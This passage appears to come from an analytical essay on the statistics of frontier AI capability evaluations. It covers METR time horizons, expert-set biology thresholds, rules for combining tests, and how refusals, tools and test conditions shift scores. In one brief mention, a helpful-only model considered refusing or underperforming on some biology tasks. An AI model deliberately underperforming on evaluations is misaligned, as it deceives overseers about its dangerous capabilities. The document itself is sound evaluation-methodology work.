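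The third example is closest to a capability test. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools, with ten runs per task and setting. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model can't account for this pattern, because under it success rates would cluster around one value. A beta-binomial model that gave each task its own success rate predicted the data better, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for tests of agents.

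The priors in these examples wouldn't suit every test. For the coding and reasoning data, the prior for σ favours values of around 0.1 or less. Thousands of answers can outweigh that prior, but five are too few. On Sandbox Bench, fixing the spread at 0.1 would give the prior the weight of about 400 observations, and the estimate for runtimes would be 46%, almost the same as the overall rate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before using it, which would reveal the problem because the simulated groups would almost never differ by much.

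### When one strong skill is enough

Partial pooling can hide a result that should worry a company. An attacker needs only one way in, so a model that breaks most runtimes may be dangerous even if it fails on most parsers. Astra's failures on parsers lower its estimate for runtimes from 80% to 61%. Even if Astra had solved all five runtimes, the prior worth six observations would have limited the estimate to 70%, so a company that acted only on estimates above 75% could never act on runtimes, however well the model did.

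Separate estimates have the opposite fault. If Astra's true success rate were 45% in every group, at least one of the three groups would still score 80% or more in about 22% of tests, because two of them are so small. A company that reacted to the highest group score would often raise a false alarm, and would do so more often if it divided the tasks into more groups.

**Using difficulty as a predictor** reduces the conflict. The tester moves each group towards the rate expected for tasks of its difficulty, instead of towards the overall average. Luettgau and colleagues did this with GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty.

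The Sandbox Bench results provide some evidence that the runtimes were easier for models in general. GPT-5.6 Sol and two less capable GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, each solved only one target, and in all three cases it was a runtime. These results aren't independent, since the models are related and may have solved the same target.

If a tester had good reason to expect a success rate of 70% on runtimes, a prior worth six observations would give an estimate of 75% instead of 61%. That expectation would need to come from evidence other than Astra's own score. A group that is easy to break into isn't necessarily less dangerous, because the harm depends on what the software protects.

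**Estimating each task separately** prevents a group average from hiding a strong result. With many runs per task, the tester can find which targets a model breaks reliably. OpenAI reports only whether Astra succeeded on each target, so the published results don't show whether it would succeed again. But each success proves that Astra can break that target. The list of ten broken targets doesn't depend on the choice of prior, and it is more useful than any group estimate to a company deciding which software to strengthen.

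**Reporting the chance that a group exceeds a limit** makes better use of the uncertainty than comparing one estimate with the limit. Luettgau and colleagues note that with a 25% limit, a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%.

Suppose a company is concerned if the true success rate on runtimes is above 50%. The chance that Astra exceeds this limit is 78% with the prior worth six observations, 88% with the weaker prior and 58% with the stronger one. A company that acts on a 25% chance would act in all three cases, so it wouldn't need to settle which prior is right. The choice would matter if the company acted only above 70%, because it would then not act under the stronger prior.

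The company could also calculate the chance that at least one group exceeds 50%, which is 87% with the prior worth six observations. The same prior gives 79% before any group's results are included, because there are three groups and the limit is close to the average, so the results add only eight percentage points. A company can reduce the influence of this setup by deciding before the test which skills would be dangerous on their own, setting a limit for each, and reporting the chance for each group as well as the combined figure.

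## Estimating ability from task difficulty: METR's time horizons

If testers can place every task on a single scale of difficulty, they can use a model's results on easier tasks to estimate how it will do on harder ones. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs the model about six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the model spends on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

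*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks from 79 families of related tasks. Tasks typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

### Fitting the curve

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

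Here t is the length of the task and p is the model's chance of success. The model's ability raises α, and β measures how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. The length at which the success rate is q follows from the same equation:

log₂(t) = (α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β

At 50%, the term with q is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose two models, A and B, each attempt 40 tasks once, ten at each of four lengths.

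| Task length | A solves | Fitted rate for A | B solves | Fitted rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 91% | 10 of 10 | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 68% | 10 of 10 | 99% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 32% | 9 of 10 | 93% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 9% | 7 of 10 | 68% |

With t in hours, the best fit for A has α and β both at about 0.76, which gives a 50% horizon of two hours. None of the tasks takes two hours, but the curve is fitted to all 40 results. The 95% interval runs from 54 minutes to 4.4 hours and contains every horizon that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject at the 5% level. This test compares how well different curves explain the results.

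For B, α is about 4.40 and β about 0.91, so the horizon is 29 hours. The 95% interval runs from 12 hours to about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

B's upper limit is so high because its success rate stays above 50% at every task length in the test. The horizon estimate therefore depends on how steeply success falls beyond 16 hours, and B's four failures are the only evidence of that. A steep curve reaches 50% soon after 16 hours, but a shallow curve that fits the results almost as well reaches it thousands of hours later. The lower limit is much more certain, because a model with a horizon of a few hours would rarely solve seven of ten 16-hour tasks.

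### When models solve almost everything

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had the same problem on METR's real tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate. METR estimated that only 19 of the tasks took people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably.

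METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then runs, and refits the curve each time. If a model fails few long tasks, some of the resampled sets contain hardly any failures, and the curves fitted to them fall to 50% success at lengths far beyond the longest task.

If a company considered a 40-hour horizon dangerous, the estimate of 12 hours would look safe, but the interval would not rule out 40 hours. The lower limit can still show that a model has passed a threshold of, say, four hours.

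In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons double every 196 days over the long run. At that pace, if the longest tasks in a set are four times the best model's current horizon, the best horizon would reach that length in about 13 months.

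Replacing the tasks is expensive because people have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Gekker and colleagues advise testing within a margin of the critical level of difficulty. That would save money on easy tasks, but the long, expensive ones would still be necessary if the critical level lies among them.

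Cotra doubts that human time will remain a good measure of difficulty for much longer tasks. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts, whereas one person has to hold a one-hour debugging problem in mind as a whole. If AI agents can divide projects this way, a model that reliably completes two-week tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length, and a longer horizon would add little information. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a large project cleanly is hard.

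### Errors in the scale

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals for horizons by 14%. A systematic error could matter much more. If all the times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the usual method counts only the people who succeeded.

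The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but it can change whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. A release decision can therefore remain in doubt even when the trend is well established.

METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line did, mainly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

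For the strongest models, the methods nearly agreed. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the current set must follow the same line. If the curve flattened again beyond 30 hours, a small improvement in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon. An interval calculated from the straight-line formula doesn't allow for this.

How long a task takes people also predicts AI success much less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found only a weak relationship for tasks about understanding videos. A company that wanted a time horizon for laboratory or cyber tasks would first have to show that tasks in that field that take people longer are also harder for models.

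### Which success rate to use

The choice of success rate can change the estimated time horizon more than any of these errors. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Two points determine a logistic curve, so we can calculate the horizons at other success rates from these figures.

| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
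|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 10% | 34 hours |
| 1% | about 640 hours |

Only the 50% and 80% figures are METR's. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 10% and 1% figures depend on the curve keeping its shape for tasks that GPT-5 nearly always fails.

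**Irregular's method** uses a similar curve to find the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 10%. Irregular expects the model to nearly always solve easy tasks, succeed less often as difficulty rises through a middle range, and almost always fail beyond a boundary.

Irregular's levels don't require human completion times, so they work well for challenges that nobody has solved. But each level needs enough tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges in FrontierCyber and none of the seven Elite ones, so its measured success rate falls below 10% somewhere between Hard and Elite. Seven failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 35%, however, so the true rate could stay above 10% beyond Elite. Fitting a curve would narrow this down by using the other 219 results, but this assumes that success falls smoothly with predicted difficulty,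 and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

For misuse, a low success rate such as 10% is a more sensible threshold than 50% when an attacker can easily keep trying, and 80% is more sensible when the first failure would alert the defenders. Retrying helps if an average of 10% means that the model has a 10% chance on every task, but not if it means that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. Real results lie between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others. Someone who could keep trying would therefore solve about two-thirds of them, although the average success rate was close to half.

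In METR's data, every run had the same outcome for 83% of the pairings of a model with a task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would have been about 60% if runs of equally long tasks were independent. Retrying therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests. Even if that rate is low, an attacker with many possible targets could still try each one once and find the few that the model can break.

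A company worried about repeated attempts could instead fit the curve to whether the model solves a task within the number of runs an attacker could afford. This would directly measure the benefit of retrying. The measure would also saturate sooner, because a model solves more tasks when it has more attempts.

Saturation makes time horizons hardest to estimate at low success rates, which are the most relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. For model B in the example, the 80% horizon is about 10 hours, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 125 hours. The 10% horizon is about 155 hours, almost ten times the length of the longest task, and is even less certain than the 50% horizon.

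### Anthropic's judgement on automated AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it defines as progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. A time horizon can't show whether this threshold has been met, because it measures which tasks a model can complete, not how much faster a company advances. By the time of the Mythos models, METR's tasks were also too easy to measure the best systems reliably.

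The evidence has therefore shifted from individual tasks to the overall rate of progress. Anthropic has an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An index can keep rising after one benchmark saturates if others are still hard enough.

Anthropic also let METR examine internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

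The result depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9. A test of only released models could therefore miss an acceleration already visible inside the company.

Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

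Cotra also checked whether a doubling was plausible. Progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers, so AI would have to speed up the researchers' work much more than twofold to double the overall pace. Cotra roughly estimated that a tenfold speedup would be needed, and Anthropic staff informally reported one of about twelvefold. This is weak support for a doubling, because Cotra's estimate assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, and the staff may misjudge how much faster they work.

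The case for Anthropic's more cautious wording is that the evidence doesn't establish a doubling, since the interval extends well below two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

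The comparison also depends on the baseline. Cotra describes it as the 12 months before October 2025, while Mowshowitz gives a period starting in March 2024. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. The estimate understates the acceleration if AI was already helping during the baseline period, and overstates it if progress had been faster at some earlier time.

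Taking a ratio of two rates also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. But the flat stretch in METR's time scale shows that equal steps on a chart may require very different improvements in ability.

Anthropic could still have reached the threshold, since two lies well inside the interval. Under METR's 2024 protocol, such a result would count as above the threshold unless more runs narrowed the interval. Anthropic can't narrow this interval by running more tasks, because much of the uncertainty comes from the short record of faster progress and from not knowing how fast its models would have improved without AI.

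## Thresholds set by small groups of experts: biology tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5

A release decision depends on the indicative threshold as much as on the score. For biology tests, companies get these thresholds from small groups of experts, either by giving them the same test or by asking them what score would be worrying. Because the groups are small, the thresholds are uncertain too. A company must also decide what to conclude when some scores are above their thresholds and others are below.

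### Thresholds based on experts' scores

For three of its four High tests, OpenAI sets the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, the score that four in five experts fall below. For the virology test, it used SecureBio's results from 36 virologists, whose 78th-percentile score was 30.8%, and rounded that to 31%.

The tacit knowledge test uses a different kind of threshold, a consensus score of 80%, which is calculated from the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's consensus answers are usually more accurate than those of its individual members. If five experts each had a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and made their mistakes independently, their majority answer would be right 68% of the time. A good individual expert might therefore score well below 80%.

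Anthropic uses the same virology test but compares models with the virologists' average, 22.1%. A model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's indicative threshold and below OpenAI's, although both thresholds come from the same 36 people. The difference hardly matters for current models, since Astra scored 55.8% and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56%.

The High level concerns meaningful help to novices, which an average expert could presumably give, and this favours a threshold at the average or lower. But answering questions is easier than guiding someone through real work, so a model may have to beat most experts at answering questions before it is as useful as an average expert in practice. Neither argument supports the 80th percentile in particular.

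### How uncertain the 80th percentile is

Suppose the 12 experts who took TroubleshootingBench are a random sample of all relevant experts. Each has an 80% chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile, so the number who do, B, follows a binomial distribution. If B is between 7 and 11, the true percentile lies between the scores of the 7th-ranked expert, counting up from the lowest, and the top-ranked one:

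P(7 ≤ B ≤ 11) = 1 − P(B ≤ 6) − P(B = 12) ≈ 1 − 0.019 − 0.069 ≈ 0.91

The 91% interval therefore runs from just above the group's middle score to its best score. Twelve experts are too few for a 95% interval of this kind, because the best of them scores below the true percentile 7% of the time.

Anthropic's comparison group is larger for a test of predicting and designing RNA sequences, which 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology have taken. One of Anthropic's indicative thresholds for this test is the 75th percentile of their scores.

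| Test | Experts | Percentile | Interval, by rank from the lowest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 80th | 7th to 12th | 91% |
| ProtocolQA | 19 | 80th | 13th to 19th | 92% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 80th | 25th to 33rd | 91% |
| RNA sequences | 57 | 75th | 38th to 49th | 91% |

In an invented example, twelve experts score 12, 15, 18, 20, 23, 26, 28, 31, 34, 37, 41 and 52%. Their 80th percentile is 36.4%, the same as OpenAI's indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, and the interval for the true 80th percentile runs from 28% to 52%. Astra's raw score of 48.4% is inside that interval, so Astra might not have beaten the true 80th percentile, but its refusal-adjusted score of 63.5% is above the interval. The interval would be narrower if the real experts' scores were closer together than these.

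ProtocolQA was the only High test on which Astra stayed below the indicative threshold, with a refusal-adjusted score of 45.4% against 54%. The Wilson 95% interval for that score, based on 108 questions, runs from 36% to 55%. Astra might therefore still score above 54% across all questions of this kind, even if the threshold itself had no error. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when comparing Astra with the experts, because they took the same test.

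Anthropic's other indicative threshold for the RNA test is the best participant's score. The best score tends to rise as more people take a test, so this threshold depends partly on the size of the group.

### Thresholds based on experts' opinions

In OpenAI's four Critical tests, which use different scales, a model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI based three of the indicative thresholds on its survey of 14 outside experts. For the fourth, which concerns the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, it relied on guidance from internal and external experts.

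| Critical test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shells | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cell entry | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | not given |

Astra came closest to the threshold on the protein shells. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of 1,100 variants and their measured ranking. If the variants are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's score runs from about 0.48 to 0.57, which is below the threshold of 0.600. But the result would have been unclear with a threshold of 0.55, and Astra would have passed a threshold of 0.45. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288, so the experts had a wide range to choose from.

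Random variation among the 14 experts' opinions may be a modest problem. If their suggested thresholds for the protein function test had a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the mean would be about 0.51 to 0.69, and Astra's score of 0.40 would still be below it. A mistake that the experts share would be more serious, and surveying more of them wouldn't correct it. OpenAI has not rated any model Critical in biology, so nobody can check the thresholds against a known case. OpenAI calls its approach preliminary and expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

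### Two long virology tasks

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on two tasks that involve planning a long virology process from beginning to end. Graders score each plan using a rubric, which lists the points that earn marks. The tasks are relevant to Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain known weapons.

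The indicative threshold is 0.80. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on Task 1 and 0.91 on Task 2. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview (0.81) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.82), scored above the threshold on Task 1.

Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 typically gave shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often left out small steps that earn marks. Anthropic didn't think the lower score reflected a real loss of capability. It continued to treat the model as CB-1 because its other evidence supported that classification and it had not ruled out CB-1 for weaker models. It would have needed compelling evidence to conclude otherwise.

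This explanation is plausible, because a drop of four or five points on one task is weak evidence that a generally stronger model has lost a dangerous skill. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, scored 0.81 and 0.87. A company that relied on Task 1 alone would have cleared Mythos 5 after failing to clear weaker models. Anthropic could test the explanation by asking Mythos 5 to include every step and grading the answers again.

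But Anthropic found the explanation after seeing a surprising score. If Mythos 5 had scored 0.83, it would have had less reason to check whether long answers had earned the model extra marks. Such explanations are more dangerous when they lead a company to remove safeguards than when they lead it to keep them, as here.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, its upper biological threshold, even though the model scored above the 75th percentile of participants on the RNA test and above the indicative threshold on another protein-shell test. The main reason was that human testers found the model's original ideas and strategic judgement weak. Anthropic considers each of these automated tests "necessary but insufficient" as an indicator, so a high score is weaker evidence than a low one, as with OpenAI's protein test.

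This makes it hard to know in advance what result would change the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model, but objects that it depends too much on subjective ratings by perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons. On a scale from 0 to 4, two gave the model's help a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0. If the third had also given it a 3, the average would have been 3 instead of 2.

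### Rules for combining tests

Mythos 5 would have been above the indicative threshold under a rule that required only one of the two virology tasks, and below it under a rule that required both. OpenAI had a similar choice with Astra and treated three of the four High tests as enough, but did not say what it would have concluded from one or two.

Suppose each of four tests detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If the tests are independent and the company acts when any test is above its threshold, it misses a dangerous model only when all four tests do, and it avoids a false alarm only when none of them flags a safe one:

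Misses: 0.2^4 ≈ 0.2%

False alarms: 1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%

Requiring all four tests reverses these rates.

| The company acts if | Misses (independent) | False alarms (independent) | Misses (correlated) | False alarms (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any test is above | 0.2% | 59% | 10% | 40% |
| at least two are above | 2.7% | 18% | 11% | 19% |
| at least three are above | 18% | 2.7% | 19% | 11% |
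| all four are above | 59% | 0.2% | 40% | 10% |

In the correlated columns, all four tests give the same result half the time and are independent the other half, so the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. Under the "any test" rule, misses are then about 60 times as common as with independent tests, because when one test misses, the others often miss too. If the tests always agreed, three of the four would be redundant, and every rule would have 20% misses and 20% false alarms.

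The errors in OpenAI's four High tests are probably correlated, because all four use written questions to measure the same supposed obstacle, a lack of laboratory skill. If a model could answer such questions but not guide a novice through the work, all four could give a false alarm.

Correlation also weakens the evidence that Astra is below Critical. With independent tests, a safe model would be 256 times as likely as a dangerous one to stay below all four thresholds, as Astra did. In the correlated example, it would be only six times as likely. A company that initially put the chance of danger at 20% would lower it to 0.1% in the independent case and 4% in the correlated one. OpenAI believes there are several obstacles to a Critical threat, including the need for creative ideas, but all four tests concern biological design.

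The High result depends heavily on how OpenAI counts refusals. On raw scores, Astra was above two thresholds and below two. If the tests are independent and have the error rates assumed here, a dangerous model and a safe one are equally likely to get that result, so it is not evidence that Astra is dangerous or that it is safe. When refusals counted as successes, Astra was above three thresholds, which under the same assumptions is 16 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

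Counting tests also ignores how far each score is from its threshold. Astra scored 25 points above the threshold on virology troubleshooting, and its refusal-adjusted score on ProtocolQA was nine points below the threshold. Combining the scores would use these margins, but the company would first have to put the tests on a common scale.

The best rule also depends on how the skills contribute to harm. If an attack needs several skills and the attacker has none of them, a model that lacks one may not make the attack possible, which favours requiring high scores on all the tests. If any one skill would complete the attack, a single high score should be enough. When the tests are all meant to measure the same skill, as with OpenAI's High tests, an overall estimate that allows for their correlation makes more sense than either rule.

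### Retiring tests and changing thresholds

A rule protects against wishful thinking only if the company can't change it to suit the results. Suppose a company promises to act if at least two of four test results exceed their thresholds. If it can drop one high result afterwards, it will act only when at least three exceed them. With the independent tests in the example, misses would rise from 2.7% to 18%.

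Keeping a bad test does not solve the problem, however, and OpenAI had good reasons to retire its two older Critical tests. One was the protein-binding test with the revealing label. In the other, the model designed DNA sequences and software graded them by predicting how well they would work, so a model could have earned a high score by exploiting the software's mistakes.

OpenAI had started work on replacements before it tested Astra, and it published the final results of the old tests. Astra scored 0% on protein binding, where the indicative threshold was 30%, and 11% on DNA design, where it was 90%. Because both scores were below their thresholds, retiring the tests didn't remove a warning about Astra.

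Retiring the other two High tests that OpenAI may drop, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, needs more care because Astra's refusal-adjusted scores were above both thresholds. Without them, Astra would be above one of two thresholds instead of three of four, even though the model had not changed. A test that no longer separates new models from old ones may still show that they are all above the threshold. OpenAI could stop running such a test and keep counting its last result for models at least as capable as the last one tested.

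Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past manufacturers' safety checks. The test's grading can reject valid designs and accept ones that wouldn't work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, so dropping this test removes some reassurance.

Anthropic's definition of "high concern" on this test also changed between the two system cards. For Mythos 5, it meant evading every screening method for at least one target. For Mythos 5.1, it meant meeting all five criteria for all ten targets on every method. Under the old definition, a model could be of high concern without meeting the standard for low concern, which required success on all ten targets. The new definition removes this inconsistency but is much harder to meet. Anthropic's account of the tests mentions new software for the virology test but not this change.

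Anthropic reported the virology update more openly. The new software raised Mythos 5's score from 0.56 to 0.59 and lowered Claude Opus 5's from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic published both sets of scores, so readers can see that both models were above the threshold of 0.221 before and after the change. It was similarly careful with the RNA test, where it added measures that separate recent models better but still applied its indicative thresholds to the original measures.

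A company can also change the capability threshold itself. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. It says in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it made the change to track the threat more closely, and its *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the revision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is narrower because it covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants much stronger reasons for doing so when a decision is pending.

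The threshold's wording mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards, but could not replace most world-class experts. Mythos 5 might have reached a threshold in the March 2025 version of the policy, which covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic had since rewritten the whole policy, so the May revision alone doesn't account for the difference.

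Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called this conclusion much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research.

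## How test conditions change a score: refusals, tools and attempts

Test conditions can change a score more than the choice of questions does. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% when OpenAI counted its refusals as successes. The indicative threshold is 80%, so whether Astra is above it depends on how refusals are counted.

With 60 questions, the raw score has a standard error of √(0.633 × 0.367 / 60), or about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. The adjustment for refusals moved the score by 27 points. This is the only High test where the adjustment changed the result, raising the number of tests above their thresholds from two to three.

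### Three ways to count a refusal

A raw score counts a refusal as a failure, so it measures how much help someone gets by simply asking. The refusal-adjusted score gives an upper limit. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves out refusals and reports the share of the remaining questions that the model got right.

The middle column of this table applies SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures, assuming that no refusal earned marks in the raw score.

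| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. It might not, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. It would have needed ten of those 16 to reach the 80% threshold. It would get about four by guessing among the four options, or about 14 at its success rate on the other questions. Astra was therefore probably above the threshold if it knew the refused material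 about as well as the rest. But with only 44 answered questions, the 95% interval for its score runs from 73% to 94%, which includes 80%.

Refusal-adjusted scores can also make a model look more capable than its predecessor when it is only more cautious. A model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. Readers therefore need the number of refusals as well as the adjusted score.

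The adjusted score is an upper limit only as far as refusals are concerned. Astra stayed below the threshold on ProtocolQA even after the adjustment, but better prompts or tools might have corrected some of its wrong answers.

### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

A more direct approach is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse requests. OpenAI used one for its Critical tests because it had trained Astra to refuse much of the relevant work. The helpful-only model did slightly better than the ordinary one on cell entry (0.45 against 0.42) and co-evolution (12.58 against 13.13, where lower is better), but worse on protein function (0.35 against 0.40), so refusals were probably not the main reason for Astra's low scores on these tests. OpenAI compared the better of the two results with the threshold, which is the cautious choice.

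The protein function result also shows that a helpful-only model can differ from the final model in more than its refusals. The extra training can change its skills, and companies often make it from an earlier version of the model. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 for its work with human testers and for the automated tests of its lower biological threshold. It expected this version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but didn't compare the two directly. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only model considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of biology tasks, but didn't think this affected its conclusions much.

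A company could check for lost skill by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only model did worse on those, its scores on the dangerous tasks would probably be too low.

### More time, more data and broken tools

Anthropic's RNA test shows how much a time limit can matter. In the standard version, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In a longer version, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, with their scores.

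In the longer version, Mythos 5 designed better sequences and made better predictions about the best sequences in the data. Its predictions across all sequences improved little or got worse, perhaps because the model concentrated on the best ones. Anthropic changed the time, the token budget and the information at once, so the results don't show which changes helped.

The indicative thresholds apply only to the two-hour version, where the comparison with people is fair because the human participants had two to three hours and no earlier attempts to learn from. Someone trying to cause harm could take much longer and learn from failures. The longer version reflects that threat better, but it has no threshold because there are no human scores to compare with.

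Giving a model more resources can lower its score. Anthropic's protein-shell test had five conditions, some of which included public data about a different type of the same virus. Several earlier Claude models did worse with this data than with reasoning alone, while Mythos 5's performance stayed stable. A tester who used only the condition with the most data would have underestimated those earlier models.

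Faults in the test software can lower scores too. While updating its tools to test Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed errors that had affected some of Claude Opus 4.8's tool calls in earlier biology tests. The corrected scores were only slightly different, and Anthropic's assessment didn't change. But the company had already released Opus 4.8 without knowing about the errors, and a larger fault could also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI found that the grading in a public cyber test couldn't reliably trace a flaw to its cause, which limited how high a model could score. It replaced that grading step with a second AI agent that checks the model's work.

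### Experiments that change only the conditions

Several recent studies changed the test conditions but kept the models and tasks the same. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. They raised the token budget above the usual level and let the models submit more than one answer. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

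| Benchmark | Subject | Token budget, usual and raised | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench | software | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
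| SWE-Bench Pro | software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

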